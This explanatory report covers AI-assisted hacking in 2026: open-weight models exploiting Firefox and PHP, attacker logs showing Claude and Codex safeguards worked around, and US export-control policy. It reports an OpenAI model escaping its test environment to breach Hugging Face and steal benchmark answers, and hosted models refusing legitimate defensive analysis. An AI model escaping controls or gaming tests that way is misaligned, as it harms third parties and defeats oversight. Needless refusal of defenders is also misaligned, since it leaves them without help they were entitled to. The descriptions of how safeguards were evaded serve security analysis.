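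The $1,000 figure is the cost of each further attack once the set-up is in place. A newcomer would also have to pay for much of that set-up, though probably less than Epoch AI did, because Epoch AI spent some of its money on experiments that an attacker could skip. Six successful attacks at $1,000 each account for about $6,000 of the total. These costs favour organised groups that can reuse the set-up many times over a lone amateur with $1,000. An attacker would still need to bring victims to the page and make use of what was stolen.

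The researchers used GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai. None of the providers refused a request or intervened. The researchers had described their work as a security exercise, but they say a real attacker's activity would otherwise have looked the same. The providers had logs and could close accounts, but that protects against misuse only if a provider looks for it.

The team spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and failed. It does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, looked stronger on early benchmarks. The Chrome result does show that the same model and budget can succeed against one browser and fail against another.

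Ament and colleagues reported a previously unknown flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which released a fix on 27 October. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but two days was enough for GLM-5.3. The advice also complicates the case for head starts such as Glasswing. Each published fix can point attackers to the flaw, so publishing many fixes at once also creates many short-lived opportunities for attack.

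### PHP2Shell

So many serious vulnerabilities became public in October 2026 that people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without a password.

Defenders had found these flaws with the help of AI. Researchers had noticed several worrying bugs in the PHP language in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. Earlier in 2026, a team called Calif used AI to build working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). The foundation released a security fix on 21 October. A decision to ignore a bug because it is too hard to exploit can quickly become outdated as AI models improve.

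The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Mass exploitation attempts began soon after the fix. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Japanese banks nevertheless went offline, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

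The number of attempted attacks was a poor measure of the damage. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) recorded 1,187 internet addresses sending such requests over five days but found no mass exploitation, because no public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, so it had no commercial reason to understate the danger. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, but they were on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* explains.

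The danger was still real. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had an unpublished exploit that worked on standard servers under normal conditions. On 25 October, attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to break into 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers also stole login credentials. The Israeli firm Dream, which discovered the attack, suspects a group linked to China, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

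This attack is the closest the October wave comes to a case of harm from open-weight models, but the link is uncertain. Dream found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code installed on the attackers' system, along with a hacking platform set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Both of those developers publish weights but also run hosted services, and the evidence does not show whether the attackers used downloaded weights or the hosted services, or what each model contributed. The style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped to write them. The exploit was customized for one brand of firewall, which suggests a capable team that might have managed without AI. Dream did not list GLM-5.3 among the tools.

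*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another PHP flaw reopened the same line of attack on 23 November. Many servers also run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers could still find targets long after October. The flaws defenders reported that autumn are much easier to count than the attacks, but we can learn little from them about how much attackers gained from open-weight models. A rise in reported flaws may even mean that software is becoming safer, if people install the fixes.

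### Whether the predicted harm arrived

In April, Anthropic and several commentators had predicted serious trouble if abilities like Mythos Preview's spread. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon reach others, possibly including people with no commitment to safety, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, said the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos" if attackers had it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted more narrowly that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws in the following months, raising the risk of large disruptions and data breaches.

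On 17 August, when the weights were about to be released, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added another warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, though that does not make their warnings wrong.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed in early autumn. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. In his view, there would have been more attacks, but they would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a new kind of danger. He also said that those who predicted a catastrophe had made a testable forecast that was about to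 fail.

After the October wave, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) answered with a partial yes. Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but felt nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. The second post gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a disaster. It also separated two outcomes that the earlier post had blurred: technology companies having to work much harder to keep their users safe, and public infrastructure no longer working. Lambert thought only the first had happened so far.

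Events up to early December fit this description fairly well. Anthropic was right that the ability would spread quickly, and it said only that the consequences "could" be severe, which a quiet autumn doesn't refute. Chmura's forecast of disruption came partly true in an unexpected way, since Japanese banks went offline before officials had seen any successful attack. The strongest predictions have been the least accurate. Criminals and hostile states have been able to download a model close to Mythos Preview since the end of August, but no disaster on the scale Wiblin described has become public. On 29 October, news broke of a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but Lambert treated it as weak evidence because that industry had suffered large thefts long before.

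Lambert's claim about April is harder to test. By the time GLM-5.3 became public, defenders had spent almost five months searching critical software for flaws with Mythos Preview, and some of the flaws they found must have been repaired. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of those repairs. Little harm in the autumn could therefore mean that the danger was always exaggerated, or that the restriction worked. GLM-5.3 was also somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, and attackers need time to build a new tool into their operations. At Epoch AI, that work cost far more than the attacks themselves.

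People who think restriction is futile can accept that it gave defenders some time. A June commentary in Lawfare called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended that governments strengthen the security of their own and private systems instead. A few months of preparation make that work easier, particularly if software makers use the time to repair flaws faster. The delay becomes less useful with each new release if open-weight models keep catching up within half a year and repairs still take months.

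The lack of known attacks with GLM-5.3 is also weaker evidence than it looks, as it was with GPT-2. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted to October's flaws. Spies try to stay hidden for months, and companies often learn of a break-in long after it happens. Investigators connected the October attack to particular AI tools only because the attackers left those tools on a server. If someone had run GLM-5.3 on a private machine and copied only the finished exploit to the target, investigators would have had no provider's log to search and perhaps no sign that an AI model was involved.

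## What hosted safeguards caught and missed in real attacks

Attackers sometimes leave their AI tools on someone else's server, which gives investigators a rare record of how they work. Several such records surfaced in 2026, mostly from hosted models, and the providers' safeguards had interrupted little of the activity in them. Anthropic detected and stopped a large espionage campaign in 2025, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. In July 2026, safeguards also blocked a company that was trying to investigate an attack on itself.

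### A stolen copy of Claude Code

In June 2026 the owner of a hacked server went to the security researchers at OALABS. The intruder had been using the server to attack other organisations and had installed two coding agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A *coding agent* is a program that lets a model run commands and edit files by itself. The agents had saved more than 1,000 sessions on the server, including the attacker's prompts, the models' reasoning and any policy violations they flagged, according to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*.

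The files document breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker used Claude for almost all of the hacking and often gave it only vague instructions. Claude found exposed services, looked for flaws in them, wrote exploits and collected data. The attacker was careless as well as unskilled, and once asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

In all those sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because the attacker made only limited use of Codex. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the flags came when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. He worked around most of them and eventually got a list of strategies that included extortion and selling access. The logs do not show whether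 he earned anything.

The models flagged no more than about 1% of sessions here, so b, the share of attempts that safeguards block in the formula N · b · (1 − s), was very small. The attacker would have lost very little even with no open-weight model to switch to.

Identity checks would not have helped much either, because the attacker had not opened an account. He was using a copy of a software developer's Claude installation, which held months of ordinary work on websites and similar projects. An intruder had broken into the developer's server on 2 February and copied all of it two weeks later. For a time the developer and the attacker used the same installation. A ban would have affected the developer too, and the attacker had other stolen installations in reserve. The logs came from the attacker's side, so they cannot show whether Anthropic or OpenAI noticed anything later.

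This was one attacker using models at least a generation old, and newer safeguards may be stricter. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. But an attacker, unlike a tester working through a fixed set of questions, can try again after a refusal.

### Telling a crime from a security test

Companies pay *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report how they did it. The testers look for the same flaws as criminals, use many of the same tools and may need to show that they could have taken data. Unlike criminals, they have the owner's permission, but a model usually cannot check this. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore reads the OALABS case more as a sign that nobody can judge such work without knowing the user's intent than as proof that safeguards are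 useless.

People with far more information than the model also struggle to tell security testers from criminals. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of AI logs that attackers had left exposed. One set covered 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil. Some of the files suggested genuine consultancy work, including a report attributed to a security company. But the operator also had password attacks run against a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. Talos could not clearly classify the operator as a tester or a criminal even with the whole record, while the model had to decide during the work.

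Stricter refusals would also stop honest users. OALABS ran into several policy blocks from Claude while building a program to sort the attacker's logs. Its researchers oppose broader refusals and think less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably have done the same hacking. They have an interest in the matter because such refusals hinder their profession, but the blocks they ran into support their complaint.

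Some model responses in Talos's logs included requests for proof of permission, but a model has no easy way to verify a document. Approving customers in advance, as OpenAI does through Trusted Access, leaves the decision to people who can make enquiries. This works best for established security firms. Someone who takes over an approved account may also gain its approved access.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic stopped

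In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that it traced to what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a system around Claude Code to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, then a human spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

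The attackers deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and divided it into tasks that each looked legitimate. But the attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. At its peak, it involved thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day later.

A small calculation shows why a provider can learn more from an account's history than from any one request. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that each request it sends is 1.05 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary customer. After n such requests, the odds that the account is malicious are

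(1 / 9,999) · 1.05^n.

That gives a probability of about 1.3% after 100 requests and 63% after 200. If the same 200 requests came from four accounts, the probability for each would be only about 0.1%. The numbers are invented, and suspicion would usually build more slowly because real requests are not independent of one another. But the calculation suggests one reason the attacker in the OALABS case may have been harder to notice. He had several stolen installations, and at least one mixed his activity with a real developer's.

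After detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far it extended. The company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

By then the group had succeeded in a handful of intrusions. Claude had extracted data from at least one technology company, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. Banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder already inside a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed.

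Few intrusions succeeded, partly because of safeguards and partly because Claude made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic was also describing its own success, though it admitted that the group had initially got past Claude's training.

A group banned today could switch to an open-weight model. By Saxe's account, GLM-5.2 was the first such model that people widely accepted as capable of such long autonomous work, and it came out nine months after Anthropic discovered the campaign. The provider could still warn the victims, because it would have the logs up to the day of the ban, but it could not see what the group did next on its own machines.

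### Which models attackers choose

Talos's study is the broadest evidence on which models attackers use. The attackers in it relied mostly on closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and some appeared to be using companies' compromised accounts. Talos found that safeguards did little to stop them, although the results varied from case to case:

| Activity in the logs | How the model responded | What followed |
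|---|---|---|
| Building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Built the basic tool, then resisted repeatedly | The operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, struggled to improve it |
| Building a bulk-email system | Objected, then accepted an unverified explanation | The model built and ran most of the system |
| Attacking small apps inside Telegram | Refused | The attacker switched to an uncensored model |
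| Testing Brazilian websites | Refused one exploit and a fake form for stealing passwords, but helped with other attacks | About 1.9 million password guesses produced no login |
| Running an automated break-in system called Hephaestus | Showed little or no resistance | Several break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia |

The Telegram case is the clearest example of substitution. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, but the uncensored one did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets. Talos does not name the uncensored model or say who ran it, so it may have been an online service rather than a downloaded copy.

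Refusals were more useful against people who depended on the model. The operator with the Android TVs had little idea how the code worked, and so kept the tool but had to argue with the model for each repair. Throughout the logs, Talos found that novices produced crude tools they could not improve, while experienced attackers built impressive ones.

Other evidence that criminals use open-weight or uncensored models is thin. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports a finding by the Israeli security firm Dream that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models against Taiwan's government. But the use of open models does not show that the attackers ran them themselves.

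There is also a market for models without safeguards. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that its sellers advertise on underground forums. In June 2026 Axios reported that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These advertisements and posts show interest, but not that anyone used the models in an attack. A security consultant who described the posts to Axios also said that much of the AI-written malware found so far was not very good.

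Some attackers take over other people's models instead of paying a provider or buying hardware. The security company Symantec set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI service. Over the summer it received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs looking for models to exploit or trying stolen access keys. One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an agent that would find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that hijacking a model makes the victim pay for the computing, hides the attackers and protects them from bans. If the hijacked model is a private copy, only its owner can notice the misuse, and an owner who has left the server open to the internet may not be monitoring it.

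The records probably exaggerate the share of attackers who use hosted models. Talos studied files left by tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and a provider can report only what happens on its own service. A privately run model may save logs too, but they stay on the attacker's machine unless the attacker makes a mistake. Nobody knows the real recovery rates, but if attackers were evenly divided between hosted and private models, and investigators recovered records from 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, 91% of the recovered cases would involve hosted models.

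Saxe argues that provider logging used to discourage attackers because it could expose their methods and targets, and that GLM-5.2 removed this worry. The attacks in the OALABS case took place before GLM-5.2 came out, so they can't be used to test the second claim, but they do show that logging failed to discourage one careless attacker. More cautious attackers would be the first to move to private models and are also the least likely to leave records behind.

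Hosted models still have advantages for criminals, since a stolen account costs the thief nothing and the software is ready to use. Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2 privately takes eight H200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, although compressed versions would need less hardware. Uren thinks a smaller model, Qwen 3.6, could already have automated the attacks on the 14 companies from a local machine. If so, hardware costs would have been a weak barrier even for that attacker, but nobody has tested this by repeating the campaign.

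### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. It uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run its code, then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered any public models.

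The agent came from OpenAI, which had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the models had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the solution. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The breach shows how capable the models were, but because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, it is little evidence of whether the normal ones would have stopped them.

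The safeguards on other hosted models did affect the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, on its own servers. It reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected, and the stolen access keys in the logs never left its systems.

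Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". He argued that attackers already have agents that ignore safeguards, and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. TechRadar quotes his later demand that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" should have more powerful models without restrictions. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do.

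Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that Delangue's case was overstated. In his view, attackers adapt faster than defenders, so giving both the same tool favours the attackers. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. He thinks developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

The breach supports part of Delangue's argument. Hosted safeguards blocked urgent defensive work, and a model that Hugging Face could run itself solved the problem. Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. But Hugging Face does not represent all defenders well. It had specialist staff and the computing power to run a large model, which a hospital under attack would often lack. Its business also depends on open models, and The Next Web reports that Delangue has predicted they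 will be "kings" of the market for AI security.

Providers could fix part of the problem without anyone publishing more weights. OpenAI approved Hugging Face for Trusted Access after the breach. If it had done so beforehand, Hugging Face might have been able to analyse the attack with a hosted model. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack logs, which contained live credentials, to an outside company during the breach.

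## The June 2026 export order and proposals to restrict open weights

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which the order did not cover. Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 in July because no provider or government could switch off its copy. US export rules generally exclude material that is already public, so a government that wants to limit open-weight models has to act before publication or target the companies that supply, host and buy them.

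### The order and its end

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either one. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

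Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the Commerce Department privately informs one company that it now needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

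Checking nationality at login would not have been enough to comply. Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign contractor could also count as having access if they used a company's internal software that automatically sent prompts to Fable 5. Anthropic could not immediately separate these users from the rest, so American customers lost the models too.

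The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to the Amazon researchers' method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which was largely to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in the researchers' report.

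The administration disagreed, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing includes no technical evidence against the company's tests.

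If those tests were right, the order did almost nothing to stop the reported technique, because attackers could use other models instead. But the order covered everything the two models could do, and in June no open-weight model matched Mythos 5's strongest hacking abilities. To reach those abilities through Fable 5, an attacker would have had to defeat its safeguards much more broadly, which no tester had managed. The order therefore guarded against a possible future failure of those safeguards, but it also took the models away from defenders.

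Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline because the letter did not cover it. A third letter on 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back online the next day.

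By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and announced four commitments. It would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. None of the commitments applies to other developers, but the episode also affected them. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". Those tools work on American providers of hosted models, but Z.ai had nothing comparable to lose once GLM-5.2's weights were public.

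### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's order treated remote use of Fable 5 from abroad as an export of the model, although a user in Toronto, for example, receives only text and the model stays on a server. In three earlier advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export-control bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote use. The bill suggests that the bureau does not already have that power.

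A similar problem arises under the rules for foreigners inside the United States, which treat an American company's release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as a *deemed export*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights.

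The department's best reply involves *distillation*, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access to it begins to resemble handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule covers ordinary software's source code but not its *object code*, the version that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the chance that someone will copy a model through its answers should not make each chat a release.

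The order also relied on two provisions in unusual ways. One concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to Canadians and Germans too. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the required consultation process and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

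A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The challengers' legal arguments look strong, but Cremean (2026) expects courts to uphold the government's export decisions, as they usually have. Until a court or Congress settles the question, the government can threaten to use the power again.

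### Why published weights fall outside the rules

American export rules do not apply to *published* software and technology, meaning material that anyone can obtain. Once a developer posts a model's weights for public download, neither the developer nor the people who copy them normally need a licence. Under the June order's reasoning, letting a foreigner ask Fable 5 a single question required permission, but giving that person a complete copy of GLM-5.2 did not.

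The exclusion exists partly because a licence requirement cannot stop foreigners from getting what they can already download. It also protects free speech. The government can make exceptions, as it did in the 1990s when it counted posting encryption code online as an export, but no such exception exists for weights.

The Biden administration kept open-weight models exempt even when it set out to control closed ones. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the requirement excluded open-weight models and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced open-weight one. The threshold would therefore have risen with each larger open release, including Chinese ones, which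 in effect made marginal risk part of the law.

Further training could bring a published model back under the rule's licensing requirements, but only if it used more than 2.5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations or 25% of the computing used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the rule would not have covered the most common kind of tampering. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and did not enforce it.

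### Where a government could still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The table lists six points at which governments have acted or might act, only some of which involve export law.

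| Point of control | What it can limit | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training and running large models abroad | Weights already published | Export controls in force |
| Distillation | Copying a hosted model's abilities | Answers already collected; less protected providers | Anthropic's own defences in force; no general federal policy by mid-October |
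| Blacklisting | A developer's access to American goods | Copies already downloaded | No listings over distillation by mid-October |
| Government procurement | Use by agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else, including criminals | Bills, not law, in mid-October |
| Commercial hosting | Use through a company's servers | Private machines and foreign hosts | A proposal; each host sets its own policy |
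| Pre-release testing | Dangerous domestic releases | Foreign releases | Voluntary |

Chip controls are the most established of these because chips are physical. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that export controls have worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. A developer that cannot buy enough chips may train its next model later, or train a weaker one. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but not secure a lasting American lead. A delay still helps against misuse because it gives defenders more time to prepare. Chip controls would have done nothing about GLM-5.2 after 16 June, except perhaps make the model more expensive to run in some countries.

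Distillation connects hosted safeguards with open weights more directly than any other item in the table. A hosted model's answers can help train an open-weight competitor, so a provider that stops bulk copying may also delay the open model that would make its refusals less useful. In October 2026 Anthropic described new defences against distillation attempts that it called industrial-scale. It stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, deployed a system to detect bulk extraction, and imposed quotas, charges and bans on suspected copiers.

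*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this cut the volume of extractable reasoning text by 90% to 99%. A copier would then need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount. Anthropic also puts the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million customers could still be wrongly flagged. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its figures don't measure how much weaker the resulting models become. It asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, because copiers will otherwise move to whichever service is least protected.

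The White House had threatened to go further. In the summer Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* called it almost certain that the government would put some Chinese companies on the *Entity List*, the export blacklist. Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods to anyone on the list. By mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation, and David Sacks had suggested that companies' own defences made intervention less urgent. A listing could make it harder for a developer to buy equipment for its next model and might deter others from copying, but the weights the developer had already published would remain available.

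The procurement bills cover more than the original models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as well as derivative models made from them by fine-tuning or distillation, so a contractor could not avoid the ban by renaming a lightly altered copy. Software firms might drop Chinese models altogether to keep government customers. The bills could protect agencies from insecure software, but they would not stop ransomware gangs from using the models, because those gangs do not sell to the government.

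Commercial hosts are closer to the misuse. Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) notes that any company with servers can offer them, including Amazon, Microsoft and specialists such as Together AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning ineffective export controls, points policymakers to firms that provide access to models. These firms can keep logs and close accounts whichever country a model came from. In Epoch AI's Firefox tests, however, none of the hosts intervened, so these powers are of little use unless hosts have some duty or incentive to use them. The Remote Access Security Act might not create one, because it concerns remote use of items already subject to export rules, and published weights are not.

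Testing before release is the last chance to stop an American open-weight model, because the developer still has the only copies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government still had not published the framework in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered. Thirty days may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but officials will learn little about what a model can do without its refusals unless they also test it with the refusals removed.

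### Free speech and the licensing of weights

Requiring a licence to publish weights would close the gap left by the exclusion, at least for American developers, but it would also revive the constitutional dispute from *Bernstein*. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should carry First Amendment protections regardless. Those protections would usually mean clear criteria, quick decisions, a right to go to court and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

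In the June order, Anthropic received a private letter with no specific explanation, deadline or conditions for lifting the restriction. Officials also skipped the consultation between departments that normally accompanies a licence application, which Kessler said the law did not require for such letters. A provider with other products can survive 18 days under such a restriction, but a university laboratory waiting to publish a model might give up.

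Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* is more confident that limits on distributing models with hazardous abilities would survive in court. It considers weights far less expressive than source code and expects judges to apply a fairly lenient test, under which a rule must advance an important public interest. A badly designed rule could still fail. *Junger* requires a restriction to directly reduce a real harm, which is hard to show if people can download an equally capable foreign model for free.

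### The problem of foreign weights

Most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so an American limit on domestic releases would miss the models that attackers are most likely to choose. Events after the June order support this objection. In addition to the release of GLM-5.2, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) takes the government's reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got a new classifier and four commitments before it reversed the order.

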